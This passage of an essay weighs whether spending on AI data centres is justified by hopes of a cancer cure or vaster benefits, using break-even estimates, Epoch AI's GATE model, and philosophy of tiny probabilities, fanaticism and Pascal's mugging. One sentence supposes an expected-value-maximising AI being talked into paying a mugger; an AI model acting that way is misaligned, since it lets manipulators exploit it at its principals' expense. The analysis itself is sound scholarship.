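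AI might also help with other diseases. Murphy and Topel valued progress against heart disease and strokes slightly more than equal progress against cancer. If the same spending brought forward cures for all three by five years, the break-even chance would fall from 21% to below 10%. But $700 billion is only about one year's spending by four companies. Van Nieuwerburgh projects a cost of $10.3 trillion for the United States by 2032. One-fifth of that is about $2.1 trillion, and the break-even chance for a cancer cure five years early would be 63%. A build-out that large might save more than five years.

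These thresholds can be compared with what the money might achieve. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $700 billion buys about 17 gigawatts, which would raise the world's total from 30 gigawatts in August 2026 to 47. If the pace of AI research rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, it would increase by about 25%, and five years of research would take four.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research is holding up the cure, so that saving a year of that research brings the cure forward by a year. On average, the spending would then bring the cure forward by between three and four months. To break even, it has to save about 14 months if medical benefits must cover the whole cost, but just under three if they must cover one-fifth. So on these assumptions, the cancer argument doesn't justify the spending by itself, but it could justify data centres that otherwise nearly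 pay for themselves.

That result is fragile because the 30% is invented and the calculation leaves out the cost of replacing the chips after five years. It also assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips and that laboratories, trials and regulators could all move a year earlier too.

### What else the money could do

Data centres could pass the break-even test without being the best way to pursue a cure. Murphy and Topel compared the cost of ordinary research with its potential benefits. In 2005 the US government spent about $28 billion on health research. Spending that much every year forever would cost about $1 trillion in present value at 3% interest. They estimated that a 1% cut in deaths from cancer and cardiovascular disease would be worth roughly the same amount. Public research would therefore need to achieve only about a 1% cut to pay for itself, although they warn that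 expensive treatments could cancel the gain.

In the more favourable case, medicine has to justify $140 billion, which is about what the National Cancer Institute spent between 1971 and 2019, before adjusting for inflation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins estimated in 2018 that the main trials behind newly approved drugs had a median cost of $19 million. At that price, $140 billion would pay for about 7,000 trials.

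Some trials are very good value. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among Covid patients on ventilators. The National Health Service in England later estimated that the drug had saved around a million lives worldwide by March 2021. Doctors had already used dexamethasone for decades, so they needed a large, quick trial to settle whether it worked for Covid, rather than a computer to discover it.

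Patient data can be cheap too. UK Biobank, a health study, sequenced the genomes of its 500,000 volunteers for about £200 million, less than 1% of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. If Ideker is right that cancer research is short of data, funding several more projects like this would probably raise the chance of a cure more than spending the same money on chips.

These examples are successes, and spending $140 billion wouldn't keep producing returns like theirs. Hospitals would run out of promising drugs to test and patients to enrol long before they had run 7,000 extra trials. Computing power and trials can also make each other more useful, because an extra trial helps more if AI has produced more good candidate drugs, and an extra candidate helps more if hospitals can test more drugs. The best use of the money is probably a mixture of the two, with much more for trials and data than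 they get now.

Still, no one is choosing between a data centre and 7,000 trials. If Meta cancelled a project, it would probably return the money to shareholders or invest it in another business, not give it to the National Cancer Institute. So it is unfair to criticise a data centre on the grounds that cancer research could have used the money, unless a realistic policy would have moved the money there. The workers, electricity and factory space a data centre uses are a real opportunity cost, but they would mostly have gone to ordinary commercial uses.

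Public money is different, because a legislature can spend it on research instead. Virginia's tax exemption cost the state $928 million in one year, more than three times the price of sequencing UK Biobank's genomes. Little of each new gigawatt is likely to go to biomedicine, so it would be very hard to show that the exemption does more for medicine than research grants of the same size.

### A model in which the best investment is far larger

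Some economists think today's spending is much too low, for reasons unrelated to cancer. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) uses three connected modules to model how AI could change the world economy.

| Module | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | Spending on chips, data centres and research | Computing power, adjusted for better algorithms |
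| Automation | That computing power | The share of work tasks AI can do, and how much of that work it does |
| Economy | AI and human labour, buildings and machines | Output, which people consume or invest in more AI |

The third module feeds back into the first, so more automation pays for more computing power, which allows more automation. An imaginary social planner controls the whole economy and decides how much to invest each year to give a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

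In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, with the standard settings. The five largest American builders spent about $381 billion that year. The planner invests so much because AI that could do all human work would generate value on the scale of the world's wages, around $50 trillion a year, so getting it even slightly sooner justifies enormous spending. The same reasoning applies to getting a cure sooner, except that the benefit is measured in lives instead of wages.

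Epoch AI added an option for uncertainty because the standard planner knows in advance that full automation is possible. With the option on, the planner considers several possible curves linking computing power to automation. The curves are identical at first, but some flatten out before AI can do every task. The planner can't tell them apart until computing power reaches the point where they separate. It then rules out the curves that don't fit and adjusts spending.

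Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. They also assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. The second assumption alone had barely changed the first year's investment, but together the two cut that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still around 40 times what the five companies spent.

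This shows that a large investment can be justified despite a 50% chance of disappointment. It doesn't show whether that would hold if the chance of success were only 1 in 100. The planner may allow for failure, but in every simulation the true curve reaches full automation.

The model's other limits are at least as important. *GATE* (2025), its technical paper, explains that the first module ignores shortages of training data, a central problem in biology. The model also leaves out competition between companies and treats software as a perfect substitute for workers, even in jobs that would need robots. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub noted that a planner is not a stand-in for a market, which makes the model less useful for judging taxes and subsidies. And in this version AI can't automate scientific research outside AI itself, so the model's estimate of the benefits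 doesn't include a cure for cancer. That makes the estimate too low in one respect, but it also means the $25 trillion can't support the medical argument.

Epoch AI called the standard result unrealistic when it released the model, and it warns in the user guide that the outputs are not its forecasts and are unreliable as exact numbers. Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower, but they think the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little. It seems at least as likely that investors see obstacles that the model leaves out.

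The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, expects far less from AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains his reasoning. He divides work into easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, and hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where success depends on context. He thinks AI will mainly do the easy tasks, affecting about 5% of output, and will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. Potlogea and Ho estimate that this would raise GDP by less than 2%.

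Even a gain of two per cent of American GDP, about $630 billion a year, would cover the yearly cost of 74 gigawatts of data centres at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. But Altman's proposed factory would build that much in 74 weeks. So on Acemoglu's view, ordinary economic gains might justify roughly the present scale of data centres, but not many years of growth at the pace the industry wants. His estimate is probably too low, because AI can now do many tasks that looked hard when he made it in 2024, but productivity statistics do not yet show that it was wrong.

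*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that the companies expect at least to break even, and calculates how productive AI would have to become for that to happen. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, and further breakthroughs could take the total to 58. This method is a good way to find out what investors must believe, but it can't show that they are right. Applied to the railway shares of the 1840s, it would have predicted about four times the revenue that the lines later earned.

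## What happens to expected value when the benefit has no upper limit?

The chance needed to justify the spending falls as the promised benefit grows. If an immediate cure for cancer is worth $50 trillion, spending $700 billion on data centres would break even if it raised the chance of that cure by 1.4 percentage points, or 1 in 71. Hassabis promises more, because he talks about curing all disease. There is no standard price for ending disease, but a rough substitute is Scott and colleagues' figure of $367 trillion for slowing ageing enough to give Americans ten more years of life. For a benefit that large, raising the chance by 1 in 520 would be enough.

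The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a far larger benefit in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support ten billion people. That makes 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom was writing about technology in general, but anyone who thinks AI would help humanity reach the stars can use his numbers.

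| Promised benefit | Rough value | Added chance that would justify $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | $50 trillion | 1 in 71 |
| Ageing slowed by ten years | $367 trillion | 1 in 520 |
| 10²³ future lives at $14.2 million each | $1.4 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 2 quintillion |

(The last row applies the value of a statistical life to people who may never exist, which is far beyond its purpose.)

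With a benefit as large as the one in the last row, the required chance would be only 1 in 20 quadrillion even if the data centres cost $70 trillion, well over half of what the world produces in a year. Nobody could show that the real chance is lower than that, so by this reasoning no price would be too high.

Discounting would block this argument. At 3% a year, $1.4 × 10³⁰ arriving in 2,400 years is worth less than a dollar today. The discount rate hardly affected the odds for a cancer cure, but here it determines the answer. Bostrom notes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, usually refuse to discount moral goods.

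Bostrom's own conclusion is also a poor argument for haste. Galaxies last billions of years, so a few years' delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, getting the benefits five years sooner doesn't justify even a 1 in 200 million increase in the risk. Speed matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive now, since they could die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom thinks such a person has to balance speed against safety.

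His figure of 10²³ is finite. The benefit has no upper limit if someone assigns even a small probability to a universe that can hold more people, or hold them for longer, a smaller probability to a still larger universe, and so on without end.

### The St Petersburg game

Mathematicians have known since 1713 that expected value behaves strangely when there is no largest prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits the problem to Nicolaus Bernoulli. In the standard version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of flips. Heads on the first flip pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, and so on. The expected value is

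½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … ,

which grows without limit. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any price to play. Bernoulli observed that no sensible person would give even 20 coins, and the chance of winning more than $20 is only 1 in 16.

The infinite expected value comes entirely from prizes too large for anyone to pay. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the game's expected value is $41.

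When the benefit has no upper limit, expected value can no longer rank the options. Adding a dollar to every prize in a game with infinite expected value clearly improves the game, but its expected value is still infinite. A coin toss for the right to play is worse than playing, yet it also has infinite expected value. Games that mix growing prizes with growing losses may have no expected value at all, because the total can depend on the order in which one adds up the terms. A technology that might do unlimited good or unlimited harm could present the same problem.

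Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. If utility rises with the logarithm of the prize, and the player has no other money, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed $4. But Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that this answer can fail with a different prize. If the game pays in days of life, and each extra day is worth as much as the one before, its expected value is infinite again.

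### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that a similar problem arises without infinite sums. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

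| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

A person who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a certain year of life for almost certain death that night, even though each trade looks favourable.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to rank risky options must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A timid theory denies that a large enough increase in the reward can always make up for a slight fall in its chance. If a theory isn't timid, a series of trades, each for a better option, can lead from a certain reward to a larger one with any chance above zero, however small. If the theory is also transitive, then whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.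 It must therefore rank the final long shot above the certain reward, which makes it reckless.

Under a reckless theory, the dying person should take every trade. Other philosophers call this recklessness fanaticism. Maximising expected value is reckless whenever value has no upper limit, and it leads to an obsession with infinite rewards, since even a tiny chance of one outweighs any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who can either build a utopia or research ways to achieve infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and keep doing so even as success looks less likely.

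Recklessness also makes a St Petersburg game better than any prize it can pay, so a winner would always swap the winnings for another game. Kosonen describes how to exploit this. Someone owns a slightly improved version of the game and knows that, once it pays out, they will be able to swap the prize and $100 for the ordinary game. They also know they would accept the swap whatever they had won, so they pay $50 now to prevent the offer, even though they could keep the improved game's prize for free by refusing the swap.

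A timid person turns down one of the devil's trades, and this refusal seems fairly harmless when only one life is at stake. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Francis changes the tickets so that each saves ten times as many lives as the one before. Refusing then means letting a vast number of people die in order to avoid a tiny extra risk of saving nobody.

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to make timidity even harder to defend. At first, a ticket has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose the prize is changed so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This is surely an improvement, because it risks one life to save 9,000 more. Another change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who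 is timid about this choice thinks the final raffle is no better than the original, so they must either think that at least one of the changes was not an improvement or give up transitivity.

Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade without approving of the result. But if they prefer each of the devil's tickets to the one before, and the first ticket to the last, they would pay a cent for each swap and end up with the original ticket and $500 less. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, though they think their argument makes it reasonable to take that option more seriously.

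### A ceiling on wealth, but perhaps not on life

The most common way to avoid recklessness is to say that utility has an upper bound. Economists already assume one when they use a standard formula for the utility of consuming an amount *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 they replace the formula with the logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli did. Above 1, which many economists think is realistic, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes −1/*c*. If consumption today is 1, utility is −1. Doubling consumption raises it to −0.5 and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to −0.1, but no amount of consumption can raise it above zero. (The minus signs don't mean that life is bad, as only the differences matter here.)

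The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain people get as they become richer.

| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The ceiling makes long shots much less attractive. Suppose that a society gives up a share *s* of its consumption for a chance *p* of limitless consumption. With γ = 2, success brings its utility to 0 and failure leaves it at −1/(1 − *s*). The gamble beats the status quo only if

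(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *s*) < 1, which means *p* > *s*.

So a society that gave up 3.63% of its consumption would need more than a 3.63% chance of success, even if success made everyone infinitely rich. The 3.63% figure is the share of GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American build-out to take. The calculation assumes that the sacrifice and the reward last equally long, and a longer-lasting reward would lower the required chance. The economist Charles Jones uses the same formula to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers.

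Longer life may be different, because the formula describes how much a person consumes in a year, not how many years they live. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people with far less money, but he sees no clear reason why extra years of healthy life must lose value in the same way. If every year is as good as the last, a million years are worth a million times as much as one. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually stop being worth living, but Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of such a limit.

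Discounting future benefits would create an upper limit anyway. At 3% a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth only about as much as 33 such years today. But discounting lives is disputed, so this limit is much more controversial than the one on wealth.

The value of a cancer cure doesn't depend on whether benefits have an upper limit, because the two or three years it would add to the average life are far below any plausible limit. The question matters only when the promised benefit is far longer lives or vastly more of them.

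### Can the number of lives have a ceiling too?

Decision theory allows an upper limit on the value of lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that an outcome with twice as much welfare need not have twice the utility. Suppose the best possible future had the utility of 1,000 cancer cures. Spending $700 billion would then be justified only if it raised the chance of that future by at least 1 in 71,000, no matter how many galaxies humanity might settle.

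The moral case for such a ceiling is much weaker than the case for a ceiling on the value of wealth. A tenth car does less for its owner than the first, but the ten-billionth person cured gains as much as the first. Kosonen uses a choice between two coin tosses to show how badly the ceiling can go wrong. The first creates a large number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates far more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. If the value of the smaller number of lives is already close to the ceiling, the extra headache can outweigh all the extra lives.

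If value has an upper limit, the value of helping people also depends, oddly, on how close the universe already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then be trivial, just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a way to avoid this by giving each region of the universe its own limit and adding up the results. But then no number of happy lives in a distant galaxy already near its limit could make up for a large loss on Earth.

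Recklessness can return if someone is even slightly unsure that value has a ceiling. Suppose they are 99% sure that it does, but give a 1% weight to a theory on which it doesn't. If they combine the theories by taking a weighted sum of the utilities, the total has no ceiling, because 1% of something unlimited is still unlimited. They could avoid this by following only the theory they find most likely, as some philosophers suggest, but then they would be ignoring every other moral view they take seriously.

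### Ignoring tiny chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen recounts several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet, a mathematician, chose 1 in 144,768. Among recent philosophers, Bradley Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion and allows people to set somewhat different thresholds, while Nicholas Smith argues that ignoring tiny chances is rationally permissible but not required.

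Each of these thresholds either allows some bad gambles or rules out some good ones. Under Monton's threshold, if value has no upper limit, someone should still give up any certain good for a chance just above 1 in 2 quadrillion of a large enough reward. This is hardly more sensible than doing so for a chance just below the threshold. A vague threshold might help, but it would be hard to apply to a particular budget.

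The result can also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. A 20% chance of a cancer cure within 20 years is well worth considering. Spread evenly over those years, it is about a 1 in 36,500 chance each day, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who applied the threshold to each day separately would ignore the cure.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible results from worst to best and ignores only the extremes, except to break ties. The cure would then count no matter which day it arrived. But this version still treats chances just above and just below the threshold very differently, and Kosonen shows that a person who follows it can pay for something they could have kept for free.

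Ignoring small chances also causes a problem when many of them add up. In the earlier invented cancer example, a new gigawatt raises the chance of a cure by 0.14 percentage points, or about 1 in 700. A gigawatt supplies half a million chips at two kilowatts each, so each chip adds about 1 in 360 million to the chance. A buyer who used Buffon's threshold would count the benefit of the whole gigawatt but ignore the benefit of every chip in it. Kosonen makes the same point with a set of asteroid defences. Each is very unlikely to hit the asteroid, so each operator ignores the chance and does nothing, although the defences together would probably have saved the Earth.

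### Ruling out only the clearly worse option

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues instead that people should reject stochastically dominated options but are otherwise free to choose. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of success, and more likely to reach at least one level.

This seems too weak to be much use. Suppose one option saves one person for certain and another has a one in four chance of saving five. The safe option is more likely to save at least one person, and the risky option is more likely to save five, so neither dominates. But people are also uncertain about how well things are going elsewhere, which can change the comparison. The table simplifies an example in Kosonen and shows four equally likely cases.

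| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People saved elsewhere, whatever one does | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the risky option | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The safe option now leads to a total of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the risky option to 1, 2, 3 or 5, with a one in four chance of each total. So the risky option dominates, even though what happens elsewhere has nothing to do with the choice. In this example the risky option succeeds exactly when nobody is saved elsewhere, but Tarsney shows that a risky option can dominate without any such link if the background uncertainty is wide enough.

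Tarsney's approach agrees with expected value in many ordinary cases. But one option dominates another much less easily when a tiny chance of an enormous reward is involved, so the theory usually allows people to turn such gambles down. Russell objects that this is only a "half-hearted" rejection of recklessness. When neither option dominates, the theory doesn't rank them, so it gives no reason to call the reckless choice a mistake. Under this theory, a government that staked its whole budget on a 1 in 2 quintillion chance of an enormous reward might be doing nothing wrong.

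### Might recklessness be right?

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, whose argument Russell examines, uses stochastic dominance to defend recklessness. If recklessness is wrong, some long shot is no better than a certain good. Wilkinson then adds to both options the amount of happiness in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. If that amount is uncertain enough, the long shot plus the past happiness stochastically dominates the certain good plus the same happiness, so the long shot is better.

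Yet if archaeologists found out exactly how happy those people had been, the past would add the same fixed amount to both options, whatever that amount was, and the long shot would again be no better. So someone who rejects recklessness must favour the long shot today while knowing that they would withdraw that judgement if they learned the answer. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness itself.

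Russell shows that Wilkinson's argument for recklessness contradicts itself. The argument relies on the principle that if one option is no better than another whatever the answer to a question turns out to be, it is no better before the answer is known. Suppose one of two St Petersburg games pays slightly more than the other. By stochastic dominance, it is the better game. But if recklessness is correct, any prize it actually pays is worth less than the chance to play the other game, so Wilkinson's principle implies that it is not better. The principle and stochastic dominance together therefore rule out recklessness and cannot be used to support it.

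Weaker principles that cover only a finite number of possibilities avoid the contradiction, and with some further assumptions they still support a form of recklessness. Russell thinks keeping them after giving up the general version looks unprincipled, because the reasons for accepting each are so similar. He concludes that he doesn't know whether recklessness is true and that every consistent view is strange.

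### Where the theory stops working

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, replies that nobody has to choose between these theories. He treats decision theory as a model of rational choice that works in a limited range of cases, and compares it to quantum mechanics and general relativity, which physicists use without having reconciled them. He thinks people can rationally ignore what the theory recommends when probabilities fall below some vague threshold. He declines to make that threshold precise because he rejects the demand for precision.

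In the comments on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that avoiding formal theories doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone with a settled way of responding to the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they write down a formula. Schwitzgebel answered that he can refuse to commit in advance. If the devil appeared, he would have to rethink so much about the world that he can't say now what would be reasonable.

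Chappell is right that this leaves the paradox unsolved, but a government considering data centres doesn't need to solve it. It can compare a few per cent chance of an earlier cancer cure with the cost, because the chance is large enough for evidence to change people's estimates of it, and because every theory described here except Tarsney's can give roughly the usual answer. Tarsney's often will too, given enough background uncertainty. If the case for spending $700 billion depends instead on a 1 in 2 quintillion chance of settling the galaxies, it relies on expected value in the kind of case where philosophers agree least about whether to use it.

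## Is the argument a Pascal's mugging?

When the promised benefit is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify spending any amount. Critics of this reasoning call it a Pascal's mugging. The name comes from the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should wager on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In the mugging version, a mugger promises a reward that is enormous but finite, so the victim can't refuse by objecting to infinite rewards.

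Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that he will otherwise use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. Yudkowsky thought that most people would laugh and walk away, but he worried that an AI that maximised expected value would do the calculation and pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day with a large profit. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man keeps his promises, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers days of happy life instead. Pascal values every extra happy day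 as much as the last. He gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, for an expected gain of

10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet. He could not have saved himself by naming a lower chance, because the mugger sets the reward after hearing the odds. If Pascal had said 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger would have offered 10³² days.

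### Why doubt doesn't keep up with the promise

Pascal could reply that he believes the mugger less as the reward grows. Yudkowsky argues that, on a standard way of assigning probabilities, doubt grows far too slowly to offset the larger reward. This method is a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Each extra bit of information needed to describe a claim halves its starting probability, so a claim that takes 20 bits starts at about 1 in a million.

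Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The known universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write it out in ordinary digits. If the extra arrow takes eight bits to describe, it makes the mugger's claim 256 times less probable but multiplies the number of lives at stake by vastly more than that. Someone who followed the formula would therefore base every decision on the wildest stories.

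Payoffs that fit inside the known universe don't cause this problem. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objected that Bostrom's reward is too small to illustrate it, since he would readily give a stranger's claim to magic less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance. A story that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is low enough to offset a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The 10²³ people who might live in the Virgo Supercluster are far fewer than that. So even the largest promised benefits of AI are not muggings in Yudkowsky's strict sense, unless they also depend on new physics.

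### Three promises and four marks of a mugging

Critics usually use the term more loosely, to mean that a huge promised benefit is making up for a lack of evidence. Arguments of this kind have four features, and promises about AI differ in how many they have.

| Mark of a mugging | Faster drug discovery | A cure for cancer | A limitless future |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance is too small to estimate | No | No, though estimates differ widely | Yes, for the chance that a given data centre adds |
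| Raising the stakes costs nothing | No, since anyone can count drugs and years | Only slightly, since "cure" is vague but cancer deaths are countable | Yes |
| No evidence favours this offer over others | No, though the evidence for AI is stronger than for more gigawatts | Partly, since data or trials might help more | Yes, since haste could also endanger that future |
| The person making the offer gains from belief | Often | Often | Often |

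The promise of faster drug discovery is not a Pascal's mugging, because AI has already sped up the early work on at least one drug, rentosertib. The fourth mark, that the speaker gains from being believed, is weak evidence by itself, because it is also true of people who sell products that work. It matters more when the other marks are present, because the listener then has only the seller's word to rely on.

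The promise of a cancer cure justifies only a limited amount of spending, while the promise of a limitless future sets no maximum. If curing cancer is worth $50 trillion, then adding one percentage point to the chance of an immediate cure is worth at most $500 billion, and an advocate who accepts those figures must reject any higher bill.

The argument starts to resemble a Pascal's mugging when an advocate answers doubts about one promised benefit by promising a larger one. Suppose they defend a $2 trillion build-out by saying it could help cure cancer, and a critic shows that it raises the chance of a cure too little to justify the price. If the advocate then appeals to the end of ageing, and after that to settling other galaxies, they are raising the reward as the mugger did, when a proper answer would be better evidence or a less expensive build-out.

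### The case for the charge

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, described something close to a mugging. It called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, "the argument to end all other arguments". AI Now argues that because people describe AGI so vaguely and expect it to be so powerful, it takes priority over every other way of solving a problem, and its future solutions seem to excuse any present cost. AI Now's example is Schmidt's bet that AI will solve climate change. It argues that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would work.

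AI Now also points out that the AI industry gains if AGI always seems close, because investors then keep paying for chips and data centres. Governments have made similar bets before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought general advances in AI and failed to meet its goals.

AI Now suggests that someone who expects AGI to make the great discoveries might conclude that the government no longer needs to fund science. For cancer, cutting that funding would make those discoveries harder, because AI would still need the patient records and trials that public money helps to pay for.

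A column in Prospect, *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025), makes a related complaint about costs. It observes that "any cost would be bearable" to people who imagine AI curing cancer and finding endless clean energy. Meanwhile, it says, society is accepting higher carbon emissions in exchange for possible progress, with little debate and poor data. The temptation to accept any cost is real, but it is a mistake in the case of cancer, because the value of a cure limits the cost worth bearing.

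Some of AI Now's evidence is out of date. It cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. General-purpose models have since learned to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, which used to require specialised programs. At least one advocate, Amodei, also explains how AI would help. His essay describes virtual biologists who design experiments and invent new measurements. People can dispute that account, as Javorsky does, whereas Bostrom's mugger gives Pascal nothing to dispute. AI Now's complaint about priority is much harder to answer. "AGI will solve it" can be said of any problem and used to justify any budget, so it can't help anyone choose between a data centre and a clinical trial.

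### The case against the charge

Yudkowsky, who invented the term "Pascal's mugging", thinks people make this accusation far too often. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he argued that a gamble isn't suspect just because the prize is large. Pascal's argument fails because the chance is tiny and other gods might punish the same belief, and a large prize implies neither. Yudkowsky later wrote that he regretted inventing the term, since people had come to use it for any high-stakes appeal that made them feel pressured.

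Yudkowsky made the point again in a comment headed *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. The discussion was about a calculation that gave AI safety research roughly a 7% chance of averting disaster. He didn't necessarily accept the figure, but he noted that sane people start internet companies at such odds. He also said he would not take up a long-term project with a chance of success as low as 1 in 2,000.

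Even a 1 in 2,000 chance is much higher than many risks that people act on. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. Chances of that size or larger shouldn't count as muggings. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* also criticises people who dismiss a 10% chance as Pascalian.

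By this standard, the cancer argument is an ordinary gamble. On most of the assumptions considered earlier, the added chance of success needed for $700 billion of spending to break even is between 1.4% and a few tens of per cent. If the true added chance is only one in a million, the argument fails because the expected benefits are smaller than the cost, and no paradox arises. Ideker and Kelsic, who both work in biomedicine, think AI will matter a great deal to curing disease, so they presumably put the chance that it helps well above one in a million. AlphaFold and the first AI-designed drugs make that view reasonable. But none of this shows how far building more data centres would raise that chance, and the increase could still be too small to justify their cost.

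### What a bare promise is worth

Philosophers and economists have looked for a rule that would let Pascal keep his wallet without ignoring every unlikely claim. The economist Robin Hanson suggested what Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If *N* people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide what happens to all *N*. Anyone who hears that they hold such a position should therefore start by giving it a chance of roughly 1 in *N*. Multiplying *N* lives by 1/*N* gives one expected life, however large *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. (Saving one life for five dollars would still be a bargain, which is partly why Yudkowsky combines this penalty with the one for complicated stories.)

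The penalty seems to forbid some beliefs that evidence ought to support. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When his victim refuses, he tears a burning hole in the sky. The victim replies that even this isn't enough, because nothing a human brain can perceive could overcome odds of a googolplex to one. By the same reasoning, a physicist would have to reject a simple, well-tested theory just because it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

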